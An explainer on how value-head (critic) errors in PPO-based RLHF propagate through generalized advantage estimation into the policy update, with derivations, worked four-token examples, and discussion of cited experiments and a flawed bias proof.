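# Value-head errors in RLHF: how they enter the advantage estimates and the policy update

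## What does the value head do, and how are advantages computed from it?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. People compare responses, a second model learns to predict which one they would prefer, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm then adjusts the language model so that the second model scores its responses higher. The classic algorithm for this step is proximal policy optimization (PPO).

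A response may contain hundreds of tokens (the words and word fragments that a language model writes one at a time), and a single score for the finished response doesn't show which tokens contributed to it. PPO therefore also uses a value head, a small output layer on a language model, to predict the final score at each point in the response. After the response is scored, PPO computes the advantage, which is the difference between the outcome and the prediction, and uses it to make tokens more or less likely. A wrong prediction can distort the advantage.

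### The RLHF loop

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI built an early version of the RLHF loop in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019). They trained a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 model to continue stories in a given style or summarise articles. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) applied the method to larger models and to summaries of Reddit posts. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues openly reproduced the Reddit work in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024) and documented more than twenty details of its implementation. Their set-up is a convenient example because the responses are at most 53 tokens long.

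Two models have to exist before the loop starts. One is a language model that has already learned to write summaries by imitating 116,722 human-written ones. The other is the reward model, which begins as a copy of the first with a new output layer that gives a single number. It trains on pairs of summaries for the same post, one of which a person preferred, with the loss

$$-\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x, y_c) - r_\phi(x, y_r)\big),$$

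where $x$ is the post, $y_c$ the chosen summary, $y_r$ the rejected one, and σ the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Only the difference between two scores enters this loss. Adding 10 to every score would change nothing, so the zero point of the reward is arbitrary. (Huang and colleagues shift it afterwards so that the human-written summaries average zero.)

The loop itself then runs as follows.

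1. The policy, which is the language model in training, receives a batch of prompts and samples a response to each. Huang and colleagues use 512 prompts per batch and a million responses in all.
2. The reward model takes each prompt together with its finished response and gives a score.
3. A frozen copy of the starting model, the reference model, computes how probable it would have found each token. The program deducts a penalty where the policy has made a token more probable than that.
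4. The critic, meaning the whole network that ends in the value head, predicts at each token how much reward is still to come.
5. The program combines rewards and predictions into one advantage per token.
6. PPO changes the weights of the policy and of the critic, typically with several passes over the same batch, and the loop returns to step 1 with fresh responses.

Only the reward model's output at the last token is used as the score. In training, the reward model receives a loss only at the end-of-sequence marker, the special token that closes a response, so its outputs at other positions have no trained meaning. In an example from Huang and colleagues, a summary that begins "Been with GF" gets outputs of −4.87 at the first token and 0.65 at the closing marker. The outputs before the marker were almost always negative in every response they examined. A response that never reaches the marker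 has no defined score, so they give it a fixed −1, which also teaches the policy to end its responses.

The penalty in step 3 is the KL penalty, after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. Together with the score it gives every token its own reward:

$$r_t = -\beta \log \frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)} + \begin{cases} r_\phi(x,y) & \text{at the last token} \\ 0 & \text{elsewhere.} \end{cases}$$

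Here $a_t$ is the token at position $t$, $s_t$ is the text before it, π is the policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, and β is the strength of the penalty, which Huang and colleagues set to 0.05. If the policy gives a token probability 0.30 and the reference model gives it 0.10, the deduction is 0.05 × log 3, or about 0.055. If the probabilities are swapped, the token gets a bonus of the same size. The rewards over the whole response add up to the total reward that Ziegler and colleagues gave in 2019, which is the score minus β times the log-ratio of the two models' probabilities for the response. In one completion that Huang and colleagues logged, the score at the end was 4.50 and every other reward was a KL term.

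The penalty exists because the reward model is reliable only on text somewhat similar to its training data. Two runs with the smallest model, which has one billion parameters, drifted unusually far from the reference model. They reached a higher total reward than the other runs of that size, but GPT-3.5, acting as judge, preferred their summaries to the human-written ones less than 20% of the time. Some of these summaries were missing the spaces between words.

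The same loop works when an automatic check replaces the reward model. NVIDIA's *An In-Depth Walkthrough of PPO in NeMo RL* uses mathematics problems as its example, and the reward at the last token comes from checking the answer. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, notes that many such training set-ups switch off the KL penalty. All rewards before the last token are then zero.

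### Text as states and actions

In reinforcement learning on text, the state $s_t$ is the prompt plus all response tokens before position $t$, and the action $a_t$ is the next token. Appending this token to the text gives $s_{t+1}$. The episode ends with the end-of-sequence token.

The return from position $t$ is the sum of the rewards from there to the end:

$$G_t = r_t + r_{t+1} + \dots + r_T.$$

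Many applications multiply later rewards by powers of a discount factor γ below 1, so distant rewards count for less. RLHF usually sets γ = 1, so a reward at the end of the response counts in full for the first token as well as the last. Ziegler and colleagues did this in 2019, and it is still the default in NVIDIA's guide.

From the same half-written text the policy could go on in many ways, with many different returns. The value $V^\pi(s_t)$ is the average return over all of them, each weighted by its probability under the policy. The action value $Q^\pi(s_t, a_t)$ is the same average when the next token is already fixed as $a_t$ and only the rest is open. The advantage $A^\pi(s_t, a_t)$ is the gap between them:

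$$A^\pi = Q^\pi - V^\pi.$$

A positive advantage means that this token leads to better responses than the policy's usual continuation does. The superscript π indicates that all of these quantities belong to one particular policy. They change whenever its weights change, so the critic has to keep adjusting its predictions. Those predictions must also account for the KL penalties because, as Lambert points out, the value in RLHF is the expected return after the penalties are deducted.

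### Why a baseline does no harm

PPO belongs to the policy-gradient methods, which estimate how the expected reward would change with each weight of the policy and then take a step uphill. For text the estimate has the form

$$g = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \Psi_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\Big],$$

where θ stands for the policy's weights. The gradient of the log-probability is the direction in weight space that makes token $a_t$ more likely, and the multiplier $\Psi_t$ fixes how far to go, backwards if it is negative. The plainest choice for $\Psi_t$ is the return $G_t$. That choice is correct on average and very noisy. If all returns lie between 10 and 11, then every token in every response gets a strong push upwards, and the small differences that matter show up only after averaging over a great many samples.

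The remedy is to subtract a baseline $b(s_t)$, some guess at the return that depends only on the text before the token. It drops out of the expected gradient, and the proof takes one line. For fixed preceding text, the baseline's contribution averaged over all possible next tokens is

$$\sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s_t)\, b(s_t)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s_t) = b(s_t) \sum_a \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(a \mid s_t) = b(s_t)\, \nabla_\theta 1 = 0.$$

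The first equality holds because the gradient of a log probability is the gradient of the probability divided by the probability, which cancels the probability in front. The second holds because the probabilities of all next tokens sum to 1, and a constant has zero gradient. By the same reasoning, rewards that came before token $t$ contribute zero to the expected gradient, so the return can start at $t$.

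Suppose the vocabulary has two tokens, A and B, each with probability one half, and that A leads to a return of 10 and B to a return of 11. The network outputs a raw score for A, which is then converted to a probability. The slope of the sampled token's log-probability with respect to that score is +0.5 if the policy samples A and −0.5 if it samples B. Without a baseline, each gradient sample is this slope times the return, so it is either +5 or −5.5. The mean is −0.25, which correctly makes A less likely, but half of the samples have the wrong sign and each is about 20 times too large. Subtracting a baseline of 10.5 from the return makes both samples −0.25, which removes the noise and leaves the mean unchanged. A baseline of 100 would give −45 and +44.5, which still average −0.25 but are much noisier.

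A bad baseline therefore makes the gradient estimate noisier without changing its average. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015) prove this in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* for any baseline that depends only on the states and actions before $a_t$. The value $V^\pi(s_t)$ is a natural choice because it is the average return from $s_t$, and they note that weighting by the true advantage gives almost the lowest variance possible. Subtracting the value also removes the effect of the reward model's arbitrary zero point. Adding 10 to every score raises a correct value by 10 too, so the difference between the return and the value stays the same.

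The proof assumes that the baseline does not depend on which token came next. But a network's output at each position already depends on the token there. Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023), a study of OpenAI's 2019 code, illustrates this with a text that begins "he was quiet for a minute, his eyes". The output at "eyes" is computed from the whole phrase, including "eyes", so the baseline for the choice of "eyes" must be the output one position earlier.

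Critic-free methods sample several responses to the same prompt and use their average reward as the baseline, which gives one advantage for each whole response. The reason to use a learned critic is that its baseline can change from token to token, so two tokens in the same response can get different advantages.

### The value head as a network

A transformer, the standard architecture for language models, turns the text up to each position into a long list of numbers, the hidden vector $h_t$. In an ordinary language model a final layer maps this vector to one score for every token in the vocabulary. The value head is a much smaller layer on the same kind of vector. It multiplies each entry by a weight and adds everything up:

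$$V(s_t) = w \cdot h_t + b.$$

In the GPT-2 model of Ziegler and colleagues, the hidden vector has 1,280 entries, so the value head has 1,280 weights and one constant. It produces a single output, while the token layer produces 50,257. The head can be this simple because the layers below it do nearly all of the processing needed to judge the text. A transformer's output at each position depends only on the text up to that point, so one pass over the prompt and response gives the value predictions for all positions.

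The value head may sit on the same layers that produce the policy's output, as it does in OpenAI's 2019 code. According to Hugging Face, that code initializes all the head's weights to zero, so the first value predictions are all zero and the first advantages are computed from rewards alone.

The critic can instead be a separate network. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* gave the critic its own transformer, the same size as the policy, so that training the critic could not damage the policy. This takes more memory, because a run then involves four language models. Hugging Face's *PPO Trainer*, the documentation of a widely used implementation, lists them as separate arguments: policy, reference model, reward model and value model.

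In the summarisation work, the separate critic starts as a copy of the reward model, a convention that Lambert traces from there through InstructGPT, OpenAI's instruction-following model of 2022. The reward model has already learned much of what makes a summary good, and Huang and colleagues expect this initialisation to greatly improve the first policy gradients. However, the critic's first mid-response predictions are reward-model outputs that no loss ever trained, mostly negative numbers such as the −4.87 above. Training then has to turn a model that scores finished summaries into one that predicts the final score from any point in the response.

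### The PPO objective and the critic's loss

Sampling responses from a large model is expensive, and it would be wasteful to take one gradient step on a batch and throw it away. But after one step the policy is no longer the one that wrote the responses. PPO corrects for this with the probability ratio

$$\rho_t = \frac{p_t^{\text{new}}}{p_t^{\text{old}}},$$

the token's probability now over its probability at the time of sampling. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, maximise the average over all tokens of

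$$\min\Big(\rho_t \hat{A}_t,\; \text{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, \hat{A}_t\Big),$$

where $\hat{A}_t$ is the estimated advantage and the clip function holds the ratio between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$. The usual ε is 0.2.

Suppose a token had probability 0.10 when the policy wrote it. If its advantage is positive, the objective rises as the token becomes more likely, but only up to a probability of 0.12. Above that, the gradient is zero and the token gets no further push. If the advantage is negative, the downward push stops at 0.08. The minimum in the formula makes the limit one-sided, so if other updates have lowered the probability to, say, 0.07 despite a positive advantage, the full gradient still applies and pushes it back up.

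On the first step the ratio is exactly 1 and the gradient is the ordinary policy gradient, with $\hat{A}_t$ as the multiplier. Huang and colleagues switch off dropout, the random silencing of parts of a network during training, partly because it would make the ratio differ from 1 on this step. Clipping matters on the later steps. On seven simulated robot tasks, on a scale where the starting policy scores 0 and the best result 1, Schulman and colleagues measured an average score of 0.82 with ε = 0.2 and −0.39 with no clipping or penalty. The sign of the advantage always determines whether the update pushes a token's probability up or down, and clipping only limits how far that probability moves on one batch.

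The advantages enter this objective as fixed numbers. No gradient runs through them to the critic, which learns from a loss of its own, the squared error

$$L^{VF}_t = \big(V_\theta(s_t) - V^{\text{targ}}_t\big)^2.$$

When the policy and critic share weights, each update has to train both, so the 2017 paper subtracts $c_1 L^{VF}_t$ from the policy's objective, where $c_1$ is the value-loss coefficient. Huang and colleagues set $c_1$ to 0.1, and the NVIDIA recipe uses 0.4. Both also limit the critic's movement by computing the squared error a second time, with the new prediction clipped to within 0.2 of the old one, and using the larger of the two errors.

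### From predictions to advantages

Neither $Q^\pi$ nor $V^\pi$ is available exactly, so the program must estimate the advantage from what it has, which is one sampled response, its rewards, and the critic's predictions $V$. The building block is the temporal-difference error, or TD error:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t).$$

The TD error measures how much the predicted return changed when the policy wrote token $t$. No reward can follow the last token, so the next value there counts as zero, and the TD error is the final reward minus the last prediction.

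If the critic were exact, the one-step TD error would equal the advantage with no noise, because appending a token to a text has only one possible result. As Lambert notes, this makes the action value $r_t + \gamma V^\pi(s_{t+1})$. In robotics, the same action can lead to different next states, so even an exact critic's TD error equals the advantage only on average.

In practice, critics are not exact, and the TD error uses them twice, as the baseline $V(s_t)$ and as the estimate $V(s_{t+1})$ of the rewards still to come. The second use is called bootstrapping. The argument that a baseline doesn't bias the policy gradient doesn't apply to bootstrapping, because $s_{t+1}$ contains the token being evaluated.

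One can lean on the critic less by waiting longer. Adding up the TD errors of $k$ successive tokens, with γ = 1, cancels all the predictions in between and leaves

$$\hat{A}^{(k)}_t = r_t + r_{t+1} + \dots + r_{t+k-1} + V(s_{t+k}) - V(s_t).$$

With $k$ large enough to reach the end of the response, the forecast disappears and the estimate is the observed return minus the prediction.

Generalized advantage estimation (GAE) refuses to pick one $k$ and takes a weighted average over all of them, with weights that shrink by a factor λ for each extra step. Schulman and colleagues gave the estimator its name and its analysis in 2015, and they credit earlier work with the formula itself. The average collapses to

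$$\hat{A}_t = \sum_{j=0}^{T-t} (\gamma\lambda)^j\,\delta_{t+j}.$$

In code it is a single pass from the end of the response to the beginning, with $\hat{A}_t = \delta_t + \gamma\lambda\,\hat{A}_{t+1}$.

At λ = 0, only the first term remains, so the advantage is the one-step TD error. This estimate has little noise but relies entirely on the critic to predict future rewards. At λ = 1 and γ = 1, the sum telescopes to $\hat{A}_t = G_t - V(s_t)$, the return minus the critic's prediction. The critic is then only a baseline, so errors in its predictions don't change the expected policy gradient. Noise is highest at this setting because the return depends on the random sampling of every later token.

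Values of λ between 0 and 1 trade some of one problem for some of the other. In 2015 the best results on simulated robots came with λ between roughly 0.9 and 0.99, and λ = 0 did badly. For one task, a two-legged robot getting up off the floor, 0.96 and 1 worked about equally well. For text, Huang and colleagues, Hugging Face's trainer and NVIDIA's guide all use λ = 0.95 by default. This differs substantially from λ = 1 for all but very short responses. At the first token of a 53-token summary, the estimate that uses the whole observed return has a weight of 0.95 to the power 52, about 7%. The other 93% goes to estimates that stop earlier and use the critic's prediction for the rest.

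The critic's regression target comes out of the same quantities. One option is the observed return $G_t$, the Monte Carlo target. The other adds the estimated advantage back to the old prediction,

$$V^{\text{targ}}_t = V_{\text{old}}(s_t) + \hat{A}_t,$$

and equals the observed return when λ = 1. The 2015 experiments included both options and showed no difference between them. NVIDIA's guide uses the second by default and lets the user set a separate λ for it.

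Schulman and colleagues compute the advantages before they refit the critic. If they refitted it first, then in the extreme case where it fitted the batch perfectly, every TD error could be zero and the policy would learn nothing. NVIDIA's loop updates the critic before the policy in each step, but it avoids this problem by computing the advantages beforehand from the critic's old predictions.

### A four-token example

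Suppose a four-token response earns a reward of 1 at the end and nothing before, with no KL penalty and γ = 1. The critic's predictions before each successive token are 0.5, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.7.

| Token | Reward | Value before the token | TD error (= advantage at λ = 0) | Advantage at λ = 0.95 | Advantage at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.438 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.6 | −0.2 | 0.356 | 0.4 |
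| 3 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.585 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.300 | 0.3 |

The TD errors are the successive changes in the prediction, from 0.5 up to 0.6, down to 0.4, up to 0.7, and finally up to the actual reward of 1. The last column is 1 minus the value in each row. For λ = 0.95, the calculation starts at the bottom, where token 4's advantage is its TD error, 0.3. Each earlier token's advantage is its own TD error plus 0.95 times the advantage of the token after it. This gives 0.3 + 0.95 × 0.3 = 0.585 for token 3, −0.2 + 0.95 × 0.585 ≈ 0.356 for token 2, and 0.1 + 0.95 × 0.356 ≈ 0.438 for token 1.

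The choice of λ changes the sign of token 2's advantage. At λ = 0 the advantage is −0.2, because the critic's estimate fell from 0.6 to 0.4 when the policy wrote the token, and PPO would make the token less likely. At λ = 1 it is +0.4, because the response turned out better than the 0.6 predicted just before the token. At λ = 0.95 it is also positive, so PPO would make the token more likely, at least before the usual normalisation of advantages across the batch. Whether −0.2 or +0.4 is closer to the truth depends on whether the estimate of 0.4 was accurate. If it was, token 2 did harm the response, and tokens 3 and 4 made up for it. If the critic misjudged the text at that point, the −0.2 is an error, and so is part of the +0.3 that follows it.

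If the same response instead fails and gets a final reward of 0, only the last TD error changes, from 0.3 to −0.7. At λ = 0, the first three tokens keep the advantages they had when the response succeeded, and the failure can affect them only later, through a corrected critic. At λ = 1, all four advantages turn negative: −0.5, −0.6, −0.4 and −0.7. At λ = 0.95, they are about −0.419, −0.547, −0.365 and −0.700.

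A KL penalty would enter the advantages through the rewards. If the penalty on token 3 of the successful response were 0.02, that token's TD error would fall to 0.28, and at λ = 1 the first three advantages would each drop by 0.02. Token 4's advantage would stay at 0.3 because it doesn't include penalties on earlier tokens.

The critic learns from the same response. For the successful response without the penalty, its targets are 1 at every position with λ = 1, about 0.938, 0.956, 0.985 and 1 with λ = 0.95, and 0.6, 0.4, 0.7 and 1 with λ = 0. With λ = 0, each prediction except the last therefore moves towards the one after it. The advantage equals the target minus the prediction, so the critic's initial squared errors are the squares of the numbers in the table. At λ = 1 they average 0.215, and the largest is before token 3, where the prediction of 0.4 was furthest from the outcome. Token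 3 also gets the largest push in the policy update.

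## How does an error in the value estimate reach the policy update?

In the four-token example, the sign of token 2's advantage changed with λ, and which sign was right depended on the accuracy of a single estimate. To follow a wrong estimate through the calculation, split each prediction into the true value and an error:

$$V(s_t) = V^\pi(s_t) + e_t.$$

A positive $e_t$ means that the critic's prediction for the text $s_t$ is higher than the average return of the policy's continuations from there, and a negative $e_t$ means that it is lower.

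### From value error to advantage error

With γ = 1, the TD error at token $t$ contains two predictions and therefore two errors:

$$\delta_t = \delta^\pi_t + e_{t+1} - e_t,$$

where $\delta^\pi_t$ is the TD error that an exact critic would give. After the last token $T$ the value is zero by definition, so $e_{T+1} = 0$.

GAE adds up the TD errors with weights 1, λ, λ² and so on. Each later error then appears twice. The error $e_{t+1}$ comes in with weight +1 at the end of token $t$'s TD error, and with weight −λ at the start of the next one, which leaves $1-\lambda$. For $e_{t+2}$ the weights are +λ and −λ², which leaves $\lambda(1-\lambda)$. Only $e_t$ appears once. Collecting the terms gives

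$$\hat{A}_t = \hat{A}^\pi_t \;-\; e_t \;+\; (1-\lambda)\sum_{m=1}^{T-t} \lambda^{m-1} e_{t+m}.$$

*SeeUPO* (Hu, Fu and colleagues, 2026), a paper on training language-model agents, derives the same expression for any discount factor. It also shows that $\hat{A}^\pi_t$, the estimate from an exact critic, equals the true advantage on average at every λ, because an exact critic's later TD errors average zero. Any bias in the estimated advantage must therefore come from the two error terms, the baseline error $-e_t$ and the bootstrap error, which is the weighted sum of later errors.

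### The baseline error cancels, the bootstrap error does not

The baseline error depends only on the text before token $t$, so it is the same whichever token the policy picks next. Its contribution to the policy gradient therefore averages to zero over all possible next tokens, by the same proof that shows a baseline adds no bias. In any single sample, the error still adds noise whose variance grows with the square of $e_t$.

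The bootstrap error depends on which token the policy chooses, because the text $s_{t+1}$ ends with that token. The critic's value estimate may be accurate after one token and wrong after another.

Suppose the policy has two possible next tokens, A and B, each with probability one half. The average return is 0.4 after A and 0.6 after B, so the true value is 0.5 and the true advantages are −0.1 and +0.1. As in the earlier two-token example, the log-probability slopes are +0.5 for A and −0.5 for B. With exact advantages, both gradient samples are −0.05, so the update correctly makes A less likely.

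If the critic overestimates the value of the current text by 0.3, both advantages fall by 0.3, to −0.4 and −0.2. The gradient samples become −0.2 and +0.1, which still average −0.05.

If the critic instead overrates the text after A by 0.3, and λ = 0, then A's advantage rises from −0.1 to +0.2 while B's stays at +0.1. The gradient samples are +0.1 and −0.05, and their average is +0.025. The policy therefore learns to prefer A, the worse token, and a larger batch only makes the estimate of this wrong average more precise. In 2015, Schulman and colleagues called bias more pernicious than noise because noise averages out with enough samples, while a biased gradient can lead to a solution that isn't even a local optimum.

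If the critic had overrated the texts after A and B equally, the shift would have cancelled. The gradient bias at token $t$ comes from differences in the critic's error across the possible next tokens. Two critics with the same mean squared error, the loss they are trained on, can therefore bias the gradient by very different amounts. A critic that is 0.3 too high after every possible next token adds no bias at this position, while one that is 0.3 too high after half of them and 0.3 too low after the rest can reverse the ranking. Schulman and colleagues left open how value error relates to gradient error, and suggested that an answer might lead to a better loss for the critic.

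### An unintended reward

The GAE paper also interprets its formula as a form of reward shaping, which makes the bootstrap error easier to picture. In reward shaping, an older technique, a designer assigns each state a number, called its potential, and adds the change in potential to the reward at each step. The intermediate potentials cancel when the rewards are summed, so the choice of potentials doesn't alter which behaviour is best. A TD error is a shaped reward with the critic's prediction as the potential, and GAE is the sum of these shaped rewards with an extra discount λ per step.

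When λ is below 1, an error in the value estimate does not fully cancel out of the advantage. If the policy writes a token that leads to a text whose value the critic overestimates by 0.3, that token's TD error is 0.3 too high. The next TD error is 0.3 too low, but it is weighted by λ in the first token's advantage. The error left in that advantage is therefore 0 at λ = 1, 0.015 at λ = 0.95, and the full 0.3 at λ = 0. This remaining error acts as an unintended reward for reaching texts that the critic overrates and a penalty for reaching texts that it underrates. The policy drifts towards overrated text until training on the returns from that text lowers the critic's predictions.

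### The four-token example with one wrong value

Suppose the original predictions of 0.5, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.7 were exact, and a worse critic overestimates the third by 0.3, predicting 0.7. The final reward is still 1.

| Token | λ = 1: exact → wrong | λ = 0.95: exact → wrong | λ = 0: exact → wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 → 0.5 | 0.438 → 0.452 | 0.1 → 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.4 → 0.4 | 0.356 → 0.371 | −0.2 → +0.1 |
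| 3 | 0.6 → 0.3 | 0.585 → 0.285 | 0.3 → 0.0 |
| 4 | 0.3 → 0.3 | 0.3 → 0.3 | 0.3 → 0.3 |

The error lowers the advantage estimate for token 3 by 0.3 at every λ. This baseline error cancels over many responses that share the same text before token 3, because it would have lowered the estimate for every alternative token by 0.3 too.

Bootstrapping carries the value error into the advantages of earlier tokens. At λ = 0, the whole error is added to token 2's advantage, which changes sign, so PPO would make token 2 more likely even though it lowered the expected return from 0.6 to 0.4. At λ = 0.95, token 2's advantage rises by only (1 − 0.95) × 0.3 = 0.015 and token 1's by 0.95 times that, about 0.014, so neither changes sign. At λ = 1, the error doesn't change the earlier tokens' advantages.

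So a single bad prediction does little harm at λ = 0.95. But a critic's errors rarely occur at only one position. If it assigns a high value to a wrong approach to a mathematics problem, it will probably keep doing so for many tokens.

### Errors that last

The simplest lasting error is a constant offset $c$ at every position. The weights on the later errors add up to $1 - \lambda^{T-t}$, where $T-t$ is the number of tokens remaining after the current one. The change in the advantage is therefore

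$$-c + c\,(1-\lambda^{T-t}) = -c\,\lambda^{T-t}.$$

At λ = 1 this error is $-c$ at every token and comes entirely from the baseline. At λ = 0.95 it shrinks quickly with distance from the end. An offset of 0.3 lowers the advantage by 0.3 at the last token, by about 0.15 at a token with 13 more to come, and by 0.02 at a token with 50 more to come. Further back, the overestimates in the baseline and in the later predictions almost exactly cancel.

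The part of the shift near the end of the response can do some harm, because the number of remaining tokens depends on what the policy writes. At any position the policy could end the response with the end-of-sequence marker. No tokens follow the marker, so its advantage shifts by the full −0.3, while the advantage of a token that leads to 50 more shifts by −0.02. A critic that is uniformly too high therefore discourages ending the response, and one that is uniformly too low encourages it. At λ = 1 the marker and its alternatives all shift by the same amount, so the effect disappears.

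An error that persists along one branch does more damage than an error on a single text. In the example with tokens A and B, the critic might overrate every text after A by 0.3 until the response ends 50 tokens later, but judge the texts after B correctly. The bootstrap error for A is then 0.3 × (1 − 0.95⁵⁰), or about 0.28, compared with 0.015 for a single overrated text. The average gradient changes from −0.05 to about +0.02, so even at λ = 0.95 the policy moves towards the worse token. At λ = 0.99, the bootstrap error over 50 tokens is about 0.12, which is too small to reverse the gradient, but over 500 tokens it is 0.298, which is large enough.

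The protection a given λ offers therefore depends on how long the error lasts compared with GAE's averaging window, which is roughly 1/(1−λ) tokens, or 20 at λ = 0.95 and 100 at λ = 0.99. If errors at successive positions were independent, averaging would shrink them by a factor of $\sqrt{(1-\lambda)/(1+\lambda)}$, to 16% of their size at λ = 0.95 and 7% at λ = 0.99. Averaging leaves errors that last longer than the window almost unchanged.

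Hu and colleagues turn their derivation into a bound. If no prediction is off by more than $\epsilon_{\max}$, the bias of the advantage is at most

$$\frac{1+\gamma-2\gamma\lambda}{1-\gamma\lambda}\,\epsilon_{\max}.$$

They conclude that a larger λ makes the advantage less sensitive to value errors, since the fraction falls towards 1 as λ rises. This holds for γ below 1, but in RLHF γ is usually exactly 1, which makes the numerator twice the denominator and the fraction 2 for every λ below 1. The worst case depends on λ only once the finite length of the response is taken into account. With $T-t$ tokens remaining, the factor is $2-\lambda^{T-t}$. The baseline error, which is harmless, contributes 1, and the bootstrap error contributes $1-\lambda^{T-t}$. For a token 500 positions from the end, raising λ from 0.95 to 0.99 lowers the factor only from about 2.00 to 1.99.

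### What bootstrapping buys

People accept the bias from bootstrapping (λ < 1) because it lowers the variance of the advantage. Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) show in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* that this variance is the sum of the TD errors' variances, weighted by 1, λ², λ⁴ and so on, plus terms for the correlations between them. With an exact critic, the correlations are zero. So if each TD error in a 500-token response has variance σ², the first token's advantage has variance 500σ² at λ = 1, about 50σ² at λ = 0.99, about 10σ² at λ = 0.95, and σ² at λ = 0.

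So λ = 0 should be the best choice with an exact critic and the worst with a poor one. Manvi, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this in *Token-Level Credit Assignment via In-Context Value Learning*. They trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small open language model, with PPO on 1,024 of its own responses to mathematics problems. They compared an ordinary critic with one that also received other responses to the same problem and their rewards, and had less than half the squared error. The table gives the percentage of problems solved on AIME 2025, a test set from a competition for strong school students, and on the easier Math 500.

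| Critic | λ | AIME 2025 | Math 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | – | 9.48 | 72.35 |
| Ordinary | 0.99 | 17.29 | 78.90 |
| Ordinary | 0 | 11.46 | 71.50 |
| More accurate | 0.99 | 16.56 | 79.75 |
| More accurate | 0 | 29.27 | 84.65 |

With the ordinary critic, full bootstrapping (λ = 0) removed most of the gain on AIME and left the Math 500 score slightly below the untrained model's. With the more accurate critic, it gave the best result of all the methods compared. The policy update was the same in all four runs, so the critic's accuracy determined whether λ = 0 helped or hurt.

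The two critics gave about equal results at λ = 0.99. Manvi and colleagues attribute this to the weight that a high λ puts on the observed outcome. That can only be part of the reason when responses are long, because the outcome's weight is below 1% at 500 tokens before the end. The averaging window may matter more, because it spreads the credit for a change in value over about a hundred tokens and so blurs the token-by-token differences that the better critic captures.

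The experiment is limited to one model, pass-or-fail rewards, and a critic that stayed fixed during policy training. But unlike most comparisons of PPO settings, it isolates the bootstrap error in a language model.

### Does an arbitrary value function add no bias?

Yuan and colleagues at ByteDance appear to say the opposite, arguing that any value function can be used in the GAE formula without making the policy gradient more biased. They use this argument to justify their method, VC-PPO, which uses one λ for the critic's targets (for example, 1) and another for the policy's advantages (for example, 0.95).

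Their proof starts by writing the GAE advantage as a weighted average of partial returns minus the baseline. With $\bar V$ for the arbitrary value function and $w_k$ for the GAE weights, it then removes the baseline:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t|s_t)\Big(\sum_k w_k G^{(k)}_t - \bar V(s_t)\Big)\Big] = \mathbb{E}\Big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t|s_t)\sum_k w_k G^{(k)}_t\Big].$$

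This equality is correct, and it is the cancellation of the baseline error again. It doesn't remove $\bar V$ from the gradient, though, because every partial return that stops before the end of the response contains a prediction of its own:

$$G^{(k)}_t = r_t + \dots + r_{t+k-1} + \bar V(s_{t+k}).$$

Both sides of the equation have the same bias. The conclusion holds only at λ = 1, where the complete return gets all the weight.

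A truly arbitrary value function makes the failure plain. Let $\bar V$ be 1 for any text that contains the word "therefore" and 0 for any other, and suppose the policy writes its first "therefore" as a single token with 50 tokens to go. At λ = 0.95, with a final reward $R$ of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, that token's advantage is

$$(1 - 0.95^{50}) + 0.95^{50} R \approx 0.92 + 0.08R.$$

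The word "therefore" gets an advantage of 1.00 if the answer is right and 0.92 if it is wrong, so the policy would learn to write the word almost regardless of whether it helps. At λ = 1 the advantage is $R$, and the critic adds nothing to it.

Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison (2026), in *Le Critique*, correctly note that an imperfect critic leaves the gradient unbiased at λ = 1, though possibly noisier, and that at λ < 1 the gradient is unbiased only if the critic is perfect. They advise against lower λ for language models in general and use λ = 1 in all their experiments. Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026), in *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, likewise write that any approximation error biases the advantage when λ is below 1.

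Qi and colleagues also ran into the problem when they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 mathematics problems. The model could already solve these problems, so a sound method should have reached nearly full reward. They used a variant of PPO that limits the absolute change in a token's probability instead of the ratio. The run was stable at λ = 1 but unstable at λ = 0.99. Since a lower λ should reduce noise, the likely cause is critic error entering through the bootstrapped terms. When they kept λ at 0.99 but confined the critic's predictions to the range of possible rewards, the run was stable, which supports this explanation.

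The flaw in the proof doesn't invalidate the VC-PPO recipe. Monte Carlo targets train the critic to estimate $V^\pi$, and if its estimates were exact, the policy could use any λ without bias. Using different values of λ for the critic and the policy is therefore harmless in itself, but the policy's λ determines how much of the critic's remaining error reaches the policy update. In Yuan and colleagues' experiments, the recipe greatly improved PPO on long reasoning tasks. These results are evidence that the recipe works, and they don't depend on the proof.

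### Through the PPO update

An error that changes only the size of the advantage makes PPO push the token's probability too strongly or too weakly, and an error that changes the sign makes PPO push it in the wrong direction.

Suppose token 2 had probability 0.10 when the policy generated it. At λ = 0, its true advantage of −0.2 would push the probability down towards the clipping limit of 0.08, but the mistaken estimate of +0.1 pushes it up towards 0.12. The sign of the estimated advantage determines which limit applies, so clipping can bound the damage from one batch but cannot correct an update in the wrong direction.

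The limit also resets with every batch, since PPO measures the ratio from the policy that generated the latest responses. If the critic had the same error in ten successive batches and each update reached the limit, the probability would rise from 0.10 to 0.62. If the critic corrected the error after one batch, the probability would change much less.

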